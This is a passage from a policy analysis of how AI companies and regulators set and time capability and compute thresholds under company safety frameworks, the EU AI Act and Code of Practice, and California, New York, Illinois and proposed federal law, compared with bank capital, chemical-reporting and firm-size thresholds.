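The prospect of an alert gives Google little reason to delay an evaluation. An alert leads to closer testing and an earlier start on safeguards, but Google would have to do much of that work eventually. Google has reported cyber alerts for three models, which is consistent with this reasoning. Once an alert is public, Google would also find it more awkward to stay silent later, because outsiders know which finding to ask about.

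Most of the incentive to delay arises at the critical level, where Google's main duties begin. Google must then write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body must approve it before external deployment. This burden is fairly modest for cyberattacks and weapons. The duty to add deployment safeguards doesn't cover internal use or further development, and Google may take into account that other companies' models are already as capable and less protected. It can also apply less security than the framework recommends if it judges the existing level adequate.

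A finding about automated research could burden Google far more. The framework recommends exceptional security for a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, even though this security may slow innovation substantially. Google says the whole field must adopt such security, so it could argue against acting alone.

The lower research threshold also has a timing problem, because Google can hardly find that a model has crossed it until the model has already accelerated AI development. In version 1.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly accelerate research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Under version 3.1, Google must have used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress must have sped up substantially as a result. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also counts acceleration that the company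 expects. In the Argon report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although it was automating some parts of the work.

The framework doesn't name the people who decide whether a model has reached a critical level, referring only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review from frontierrisk, considered the new version an improvement but called its governance section thin and found little external accountability.

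The cyber alert has lasted about eighteen months. In April 2025 Google thought that a model might reach the critical level within months, and in October 2026 it still said only that it couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching that level. Google may have set the alert cautiously, which is what an early warning is for, and its safeguards may have made a formal finding less urgent. But the definition of the critical level has also changed, from a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack to, in version 3.1, giving attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition is closer to the harm that matters but much harder to measure, so Google has more room to conclude that a model is still only approaching the critical level.

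## Legal thresholds in the European Union and the American states

Companies decide under their own frameworks when a model has crossed a threshold. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have added duties triggered by something easier to observe, such as the amount of computation used in training, a release or a calendar date. These laws require large developers to identify themselves and to publish or file reports. Developers still decide whether a model is dangerous and, in California, write many of the rules that the state then enforces.

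### The European line at 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A model can enter this class in two ways, according to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. It can match or exceed the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Or the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

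The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met, under the procedure set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second half of that rule matters more. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It reaches the line after

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

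or about 29 days. If the clock started only then, the notice would be due on day 43. But a company that has reserved those chips for three months knows before the first day that it will cross the line, so the notice is due two weeks after it commits to the run. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's own explanatory text, gives this reasoning: training takes considerable planning, and providers allocate the computing power in advance. To postpone the notice, a company would have to claim that it didn't know its own training plan.

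A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments aren't well enough supported, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 doesn't suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides, so a weak objection doesn't delay them. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then offer new reasons.

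Under the EU AI Act, training compute determines with little delay whether a model is subject to additional duties. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, which is harder, and the Act gives little detail about when this must happen.

### When the Code of Practice requires an evaluation

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies the timing. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the groups that drafted its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code appeared, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

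A signatory has to run a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. Until then, it needs only "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it chooses and justifies in its framework. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. A company could therefore use a model internally for months with only light testing, as long as the results were not alarming.

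A rushed or half-hearted test would not meet the requirements for the full assessment. The company must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model would. It must also give its testers enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, but this is not a strict minimum. A company that finishes training on 1 June and plans to launch on 1 July can barely fit in 20 business days if testing starts at once. If testing starts late, the company has to postpone the launch to allow that much time.

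The Code also covers cases where the answer is unclear. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that can't reach that conclusion has to add safeguards and assess the model again. Unlike Anthropic's rule for automated research, the Code therefore gives companies a reason not to leave the question open. But each company still writes the criteria and judges its own model against them, so it can avoid the extra safeguards and reassessment by concluding on thin evidence that the risks are acceptable.

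The Code partly limits that too. For the main categories of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements made after the test. They must also estimate when one of their models will reach a tier that none has reached before. If a company forecasts a crossing in March and is still studying the question in November, the regulator can use the forecast to ask about the delay.

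Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The office can let a signatory acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days later, but the signatory must send an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. A signatory must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if nothing about the model has changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from launch, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

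The deadline is looser for new evidence that emerges between those dates. If a company has reason to think that its case for a model's safety no longer holds, it should update the report "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of this. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The Code defines "confirmed" as having received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Like Anthropic's 30-day period for internal models, the five days don't start until somebody at the company signs off.

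Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. It must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the company must have no other reason to expect materially greater risk. The second applies if the company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't find qualified evaluators. A company that began searching a week before launch would have trouble meeting that condition. A company that uses this exception must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty.

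The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if it never went through the full process. The Act gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. A start date thus gives companies an incentive to release early, the opposite of the incentive in most of the earlier cases. Several leading models came out in the months before 2 August 2025, but companies release models all the time, so the timing alone is not evidence of motive.

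### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

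A fine on that scale changes the earlier worked example of postponement. There, a developer that delayed a test by a month saved itself $50 million if the test would have found a crossing, and lost $5 million through its own exposure to harm. Suppose the developer has a turnover of $20 billion, so the maximum fine is $600 million, and that the chance of discovery is still one in ten. The expected gain from the month's delay is

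0.3 × (50 − 5 − 0.1 × 600) = −4.5

million dollars, so waiting no longer pays. A two-month delay would double the saving but not necessarily the fine, and would gain the developer $9 million. The deterrent therefore needs the fine, or the chance of discovery, to grow with the length of the delay. The Act does tell the Commission to consider duration when it sets a fine.

The calculation also assumes that the Commission could prove that the company was late and would impose the maximum penalty. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide this information on request, which would help to establish what a company knew and when. By early December 2026, the Commission's powers had been in force for only four months, and an investigation opened on the first day could easily still be confidential.

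### California's SB 53

California set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The cluster in the European example would need about 290 days to reach that total. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, even if it treated the second stage as a separate project.

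As in Europe, planned use counts toward the threshold, so a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to audit but has little to do with a model's capabilities. A research company with a leading model and no customers would be exempt, and a company that passed $500 million in February would be exempt until the following January.

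California requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. California doesn't set the thresholds or the frequency of testing. The developer must review the framework once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

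A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. This would have settled part of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, whatever the company calls the release. But the definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A release to every free user seems a poor fit for that exception, though a company that called the release experimental could argue that it applies.

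A separate rule requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The duty covers only assessments the company has carried out, so a company that has done none has little to summarise. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, but it chooses how often to assess them.

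California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making false statements about its compliance, or breaking its own framework. The fine depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. In the worked example, a month's delay gains the developer $13.5 million if there is no penalty. If a $1 million fine were certain, the developer would still gain $13.2 million. Even if discovery were certain and a court counted each of 30 days as a separate violation, it would gain $4.5 million.

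The law's protections for staff probably do more to discourage delay. A developer may not punish an employee responsible for assessing critical safety risks who tells the attorney general that the developer has broken the law, including by breaking its own framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter. Staff who know when tests were planned can therefore report a suspicious delay at less risk to themselves. A public lawsuit could also cost a company much more than the fine.

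### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and would create an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are still small compared with the costs in the worked example, but a standing office can question developers before anything has gone wrong.

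The two states also differ in how quickly developers must report a serious incident. California allows 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York would allow 72 hours from *determining* that an incident had occurred, according to its governor's office. If courts read the duty that way, a developer could delay the start of the 72 hours by prolonging its investigation, so New York's shorter deadline might not lead to earlier reports.

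Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits take place whether or not the company has found anything, and auditors can compare when tests were due with when they were done. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. They would have checked developers' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. SB 53 as enacted has no such requirement.

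An annual audit still leaves long gaps when a leading model may be replaced within months. A company that skipped a test in February might not have to explain why until the next year, after it had replaced the model. If the auditor's standard is the company's own framework, the audit can be only as strict as that framework.

### The federal bill

Congress may displace much of this state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. In exchange, according to *11 AI Bills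 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), developers of frontier models would have to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo review by independent verification organisations. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version of the bill, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that can help build their successors, an ability that Anthropic found hard to rule out. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted the changes.

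Trahan hadn't released the full text by late November. There was still no comprehensive federal law when Keith (2026) described the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The current Congress ends in early January, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which improves the prospects of the version that preserves stricter state laws.

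That version would bring its own disputes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If federal law required a thorough audit every two years and Illinois required a narrower one every year, it wouldn't be obvious which law was more protective. A company that expected to win such a dispute would have a reason to delay preparing for the state audit.

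The Trump administration has opposed state AI rules. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, died in the Senate.

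### Compute and capability as triggers

The European and Californian rules use several triggers, and some leave developers much more room to wait than others.

| Duty | What starts it | Deadline | How a developer could gain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (AI Act) | Reaching 10²⁵ operations, or knowing that the model will | Two weeks | Train with less compute, or dispute the count |
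| Full assessment and Model Report (Code) | Placing a model on the EU market | By that date; full report up to 15 business days later in some cases | Keep the model internal |
| Update after new evidence (Code) | Awareness that the safety case may no longer hold | A reasonable time | Study the evidence for longer |
| Regular update (Code) | The calendar | Six months | Use an exemption |
| Summaries of risk assessments (SB 53) | Deployment | The same day | Keep the model internal |
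| Internal-use summaries (SB 53) | The calendar | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Choose a slower schedule |
| Safeguards at a capability threshold (SB 53) | Whatever the framework specifies | Whatever the framework specifies | Leave the finding open, or write a looser rule |

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are also useful for judging what makes a good trigger. A compute threshold does well on the first two and moderately on the third, since a regulator can check chip purchases, electricity use and training logs. A finding that a model could help a novice make a weapon does poorly on all three.

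Compute is much worse as a measure of danger. Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched next year with 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold, and the year after with 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is barely above Europe's. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while covering more and more models well behind the frontier. Legislators can change the threshold, but only if they notice that it is out of date.

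Developers can also dispute which computation counts toward a threshold. They can make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers. SB 53 counts the later training that a developer applies to an existing model, but it doesn't specify whether the total includes the computation used to generate those answers. Neither law's training threshold counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions, although letting a model reason for longer can make it considerably more capable.

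A developer might also keep its training compute just below a legal threshold. In California, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations isn't a frontier model, however dangerous it may be. This is less reliable in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if it meets other criteria. A company at the frontier would usually lose more than it gained by staying below either threshold, because it would be giving up a better model to avoid some paperwork. The incentive is stronger for a smaller developer whose best model would be close to the threshold anyway.

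None of the disputes at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind involved a developer keeping its training compute just below a legal threshold. This is only weak evidence that no developer does so, because those companies' best models are the least likely to be near the threshold and developers often keep their training compute secret. If outside estimates are off by a factor of two, a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would spread any cluster just below 10²⁵ across both sides of the threshold. A regulator with the true figures could look for such a cluster, as economists have done with thresholds in other industries. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, nearly four times the European threshold, so at least one developer was willing to exceed it openly.

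In practice, both laws use compute to determine which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, and use what those developers find to determine how much they must do about them. This makes it hard for a company to avoid testing altogether, at least before a release. But it doesn't specify when the company must reach a conclusion, so cases like those at Anthropic and OpenAI could happen again under SB 53 without an obvious breach.

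### The incentive to write a vague framework

SB 53 legally requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, but the company decides what to promise. The framework must cover ten subjects, though the law sets no minimum frequency for tests and no minimum level of caution for thresholds. Specific promises are easier to break than vague ones, and easier for the attorney general to prove broken. A company that commits to testing every three months has at least four chances a year to break the law, while one that commits to testing "regularly" has hardly any.

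If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, Anthropic could have violated it by overrunning its testing interval by three days, and the company's published review would have been the main evidence. The fine might well have been trivial, since it depends on severity. But a company lawyer would have had good reason to recommend a looser schedule, and perhaps a less candid review.

A developer that expects to miss a June deadline in its framework can also amend the framework in May, before breaking it. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. This is better than silent revision because outsiders can compare the dates, but the law doesn't require a regulator to approve the change.

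Companies can also respond by keeping the legally binding document separate from the more ambitious one. Nathan Calvin of Encode accused Anthropic of being the first to do this, in a list of criticisms reproduced by Mowshowitz. Calvin called Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" a weaker supplement to its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. If only the compliance document is legally binding, a company can make detailed promises in the other document and break them without risking a fine.

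This may not work. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a Responsible Scaling Policy plainly fits that definition. The law has no provision for a company with two such documents. The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework, so at least one watchdog assumes that a company's main safety policy is enforceable.

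Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin directly and, by Mowshowitz's account, defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. This argument has some merit, because tests go out of date quickly, and a company that risks a fine for every departure from its written plan may keep using a test that no longer measures anything useful. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. That fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic set out to avoid regulation, though a company can want strict rules for its whole industry and still prefer not to bind itself more tightly than its rivals.

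There is little evidence so far that enforcement has made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all loosened their testing schedules by April 2025, when their promises were still voluntary and SB 53 was only a bill, so they had other reasons, though they may also have expected legislation. A fair test would compare how specific each framework was before and after January 2026, allowing for changes the company had already planned.

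The European Code offers some protection against the same problem. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, justify their trigger points, and show the AI Office the whole framework without redactions. A company that wrote "regularly" would have to explain to a regulator why that was good enough. But signatories must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may never see the more specific version.

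## Delay and avoidance under older threshold rules: banks, chemicals and firm size

Banks, chemical manufacturers and other employers have worked under threshold rules for decades, and auditors and economists have measured how they respond. In the 2008 crisis, many American banks were already close to failure when they crossed the threshold meant to prompt early intervention. Chemical companies held thousands of studies that they should already have sent to the government. In France, an unusual number of firms stop growing at 49 employees. These records show how firms tend to behave when crossing a threshold is expensive and they do much of the measuring themselves.

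### Bank capital in the 2008 crisis

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures their deposits. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, critics accused American regulators of letting weak banks operate for too long. GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress, examined 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have been more forceful in 37. Later that year Congress introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to take specified steps when a bank's capital ratios fall below set levels.

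| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Tighter restrictions, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

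These ratios applied during the crisis. A bank also had to meet two others that weight assets by risk, and missing any one of the three made it undercapitalised.

The weak point is how a bank calculates its capital. When a borrower gets into trouble, the bank estimates how much of the loan it will lose and subtracts that amount from its capital. Until it does, the loan stays on the books at close to full value.

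Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of assets and $45 million of capital, a ratio of 4.5%, and learns that it will lose $10 million on loans to a property developer. If it records the whole loss at once, its ratio falls to

35 ÷ 990 ≈ 3.5%

and it has to produce a capital plan. If it records $2.5 million each quarter, the ratio is 4.3% after one quarter, just above 4% after two and 3.8% after three, so the bank has put off the plan by six months. If it also earns and keeps $2.5 million a quarter, the profits cover each instalment of the loss and the bank never crosses the line.

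Banks that reported losses late were not always hiding them. Accounting rules at the time required banks to wait until a loss was probable before recording it, so even an honest bank would have reported its decline late. Some managers may also have believed that property prices would recover.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) measured how late the trigger came. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. Nearly half of the banks that failed had spent two quarters or less in those categories. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering them.

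All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that never triggered the rule. After adjusting for differences in the banks' finances, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Fixing prompt corrective action*, a journal article, reports that average loss rates were higher than before the rule existed, although the severity of the crisis may explain the increase.

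Better warning signs than the rule's trigger were available. From 2006, the share of bad loans rose much faster at banks that later failed than at similar banks that survived. In GAO's statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. In a model combining several such measures, the 25 banks that never triggered the rule had an average 20% chance of failure in early 2008, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

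Regulators had placed more than 80% of the banks that failed on a watch list, where they had been for more than a year on average. Regulators could have intervened without waiting for capital to fall, but in many cases they did nothing or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed the capital threshold. The Federal Reserve's inspector general and two others concluded that regulators had applied the capital rule properly, and attributed its poor results to its reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

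Those reviews show that the trigger came late, but not that banks held back losses to stay above it. Huizinga and Laeven (2012) came closer to showing this in *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*. They found that banks overvalued real estate assets compared with market prices, and that distressed banks used their discretion in classifying mortgage securities to make their books look stronger. This is clearer evidence of strategy than the lag is, though market prices may have been too low during the panic.

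The rule did some good. In a letter quoted in American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, the Federal Reserve conceded that the rule doesn't prevent losses to the fund but defended it as a consistent way to close banks that were beyond saving. Officials also told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the rule requires, to stay well above its threshold. This kind of avoidance is useful, and an AI developer could do something similar by removing dangerous biology from its training data so that a model never comes near the threshold.

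The bank trigger was late because the firm that would bear the duty also estimated the quantity that started it, and an AI capability threshold shares this feature. But AI developers face fewer checks than banks. Every American bank reports its capital each quarter in a standard form, and government examiners visit it and rate its condition. If the bank trigger came long after visible warning signs despite these checks, a developer may well be late to determine that it has crossed a threshold, whatever its motives.

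The length of delays at failing banks doesn't tell us how long AI companies would delay. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, so they can benefit from gambling on more time. A leading AI company approaches a capability threshold because its research is going well, and it has customers and a reputation to protect.

GAO's finding about other indicators applies better to AI, because AI companies also have informal measures that can change before an official finding. One example is Anthropic's internal estimate of how much its progress had sped up. However, tying duties to such measures would cause more false alarms and give companies a reason to manage the numbers, which the banks in GAO's data had less reason to do.

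### Chemical studies that stayed in company files

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces this duty to manufacturers' slowness in disclosing the dangers of chemicals such as vinyl chloride, which is used in plastics.

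The duty begins when a company *obtains* the information, before it has decided what the information means. EPA first allowed 15 working days to report, then changed this to 30 calendar days in its *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003). By contrast, Anthropic's 30-day clock for internal models starts only with a determination.

Some chemical companies had weighed an alarming result against everything else they knew about a chemical and concluded that they had nothing to report. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) rejected this approach. If an animal study showed a significant increase in tumours, a company should consider reporting it at once, without a broader assessment of the evidence. It also shouldn't dismiss findings about a chemical still in the laboratory because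 it believed that nobody was exposed, or consider a chemical's economic benefits when deciding whether to report.

Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation, which EPA denied. They also said its penalties were high enough to discourage firms from auditing their old studies. The second complaint had some merit, because an audit could uncover evidence against the company that ran it. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so withholding a single study for a year could in principle cost about $9 million.

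EPA responded with a partial amnesty. A company that registered by 2 May 1991 and searched its files would pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would bring no further civil claims over the late reporting of those studies. It warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

The penalty ceiling gave the worst offenders good reason to hand over everything, because a company reached it with 167 ordinary studies and paid nothing more for any after that. EPA soon had to allow extra time, and said it would look favourably on companies with a large volume of records to review, but not on those that had been slow to start (EPA, 1991).

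By 1996, EPA had settled with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. By the usual estimate, they handed over more than 10,000 studies. EPA's count of 25,222 substantial-risk notices between 1977 and mid-December 2025 includes these studies but doesn't count them separately.

This is strong evidence that companies held a great deal of information that EPA considered reportable, but weaker evidence that they concealed it. Some had probably misread a vague standard in good faith. The terms also encouraged companies to submit doubtful studies, since only submitted studies earned protection, and a company that had reached the ceiling paid nothing more for it. But the count leaves out anything held by companies that didn't take part.

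EPA also planned a second phase, for data on environmental contamination. Companies had asked what counted as "widespread and previously unsuspected" contamination, and EPA decided in June 1991 that its guidance needed work. It suspended that part of the guidance and proposed new wording in 1993 and again in 1995. Companies argued that they shouldn't be liable for past failures under criteria that were essentially new. EPA dropped the second phase and ended the programme in May 1996, and it didn't publish the final guidance until 2003. Because the threshold was vague, companies avoided having to search their old contamination records, and part of the reporting duty was suspended for twelve years. OpenAI's dispute over long-range autonomy began similarly, with a duty whose wording the company itself called ambiguous.

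Prompt reporting is also of limited use if nobody reads the reports. EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting review.

The amnesty could recover only studies that companies had carried out. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the law rewards manufacturers for not testing. People who fall ill after exposure to a chemical must prove that it caused their illness, which often requires long, expensive studies that only the manufacturer is in a position to run. A manufacturer that runs them gains little if its product turns out to be harmless, and if the product turns out to be harmful, it has paid for its opponents' evidence. Wagner proposed that when a manufacturer had failed to do basic testing, courts should presume that its product caused the illness unless the manufacturer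 could show otherwise.

Lawsuits were probably a bigger worry than regulation. By 1994, EPA had issued rules to control only nine chemicals it had found to pose an unreasonable risk, according to GAO (1994), because the legal standard was demanding. A bad result was therefore unlikely to lead to a ban, but it could still help a plaintiff.

The record on testing fits Wagner's argument. EPA could require manufacturers to test, but between 1976 and 1991 it received results on only 22 chemicals, according to the GAO report *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* (1991). EPA expects about 550 substantial-risk notices a year from only about 35 companies. It says nearly all come from large and medium-sized firms, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests. A small company may therefore file no notices simply because it has never tested its chemicals.

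Chemical companies were quicker to offer data once withholding it no longer let them avoid testing. In 1998, EPA asked manufacturers to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals and said that from December 1999 it would require tests of any that nobody had sponsored. Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* (1999) reported that more than 190 companies soon committed to provide data on over 1,100 of them. One of the group's lawyers called this nearly 20 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. However, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* later found it unclear whether the programme would give EPA enough information to determine the chemicals' risks.

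These figures don't show why companies had tested so little, because a company that fears a test's result behaves just like one that wants to avoid paying for the test. The rush of commitments suggests that the obstacle was more a lack of incentive than scientific difficulty, but Wagner's explanation for that lack is only one of several possibilities.

Like chemical companies, AI developers hold private information that outsiders can't easily reproduce, but they can rarely avoid testing altogether before a release. The more relevant precedent is therefore the company that had an alarming result and kept weighing it. An AI developer can do this even more easily, because a tumour study is a dated document with a recognised statistical method, while evidence about a model may be spread across benchmarks, expert opinions and messages between staff.

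Overdue findings disclosed under an AI amnesty would also be less useful. Many chemicals stay in use for decades, so a study submitted ten years late can still help protect people. But an AI developer may withdraw a model within a year, after which an overdue finding would matter mainly for what it revealed about the model's successors.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

Economists' clearest evidence of threshold avoidance comes from rules based on size. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. During the years studied in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), a firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow stricter procedures for mass layoffs.

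Without a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. In data on the whole population of French firms from 1995 to 2007, it drops sharply at 50 employees, with too many firms just below the line and too few above it.

Economists can estimate what the rules cost firms by finding how large a firm's ideal workforce must be before it crosses the threshold. Suppose a firm would be most profitable with 53 employees but stays at 49. It must expect to lose less by going without the four extra workers than by complying. A firm that would ideally have 80 employees loses too much by staying small, so it crosses the threshold. Garicano and colleagues found that the regulations were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and that they cost France 3.4% of GDP under realistic assumptions about how far wages can fall.

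Some of this avoidance may have happened only on paper. In a study of the French thresholds for the national statistics office, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller jump at 50 employees in payroll records than in the headcounts firms declared on tax forms. Some firms near the threshold seem to have under-reported their staff or counted them differently, although the two sources also define employment in different ways.

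American banks respond similarly to a threshold of $10 billion in assets. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, larger banks faced a cap on debit card fees, supervision by a new consumer bureau and, for several years, compulsory stress tests. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Alvero, Ando and Xiao found that banks clustered below the Act's thresholds. They used this clustering to estimate the Act's costs, which were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. AI developers may also overstate the burden of safety duties when arguing against them, but nobody has the data to check this.

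The cap on card fees depends on a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank near the threshold has a reason to sell assets in December and grow again in January. A developer that chooses its own test date can gain similarly by testing before an upgrade rather than after it.

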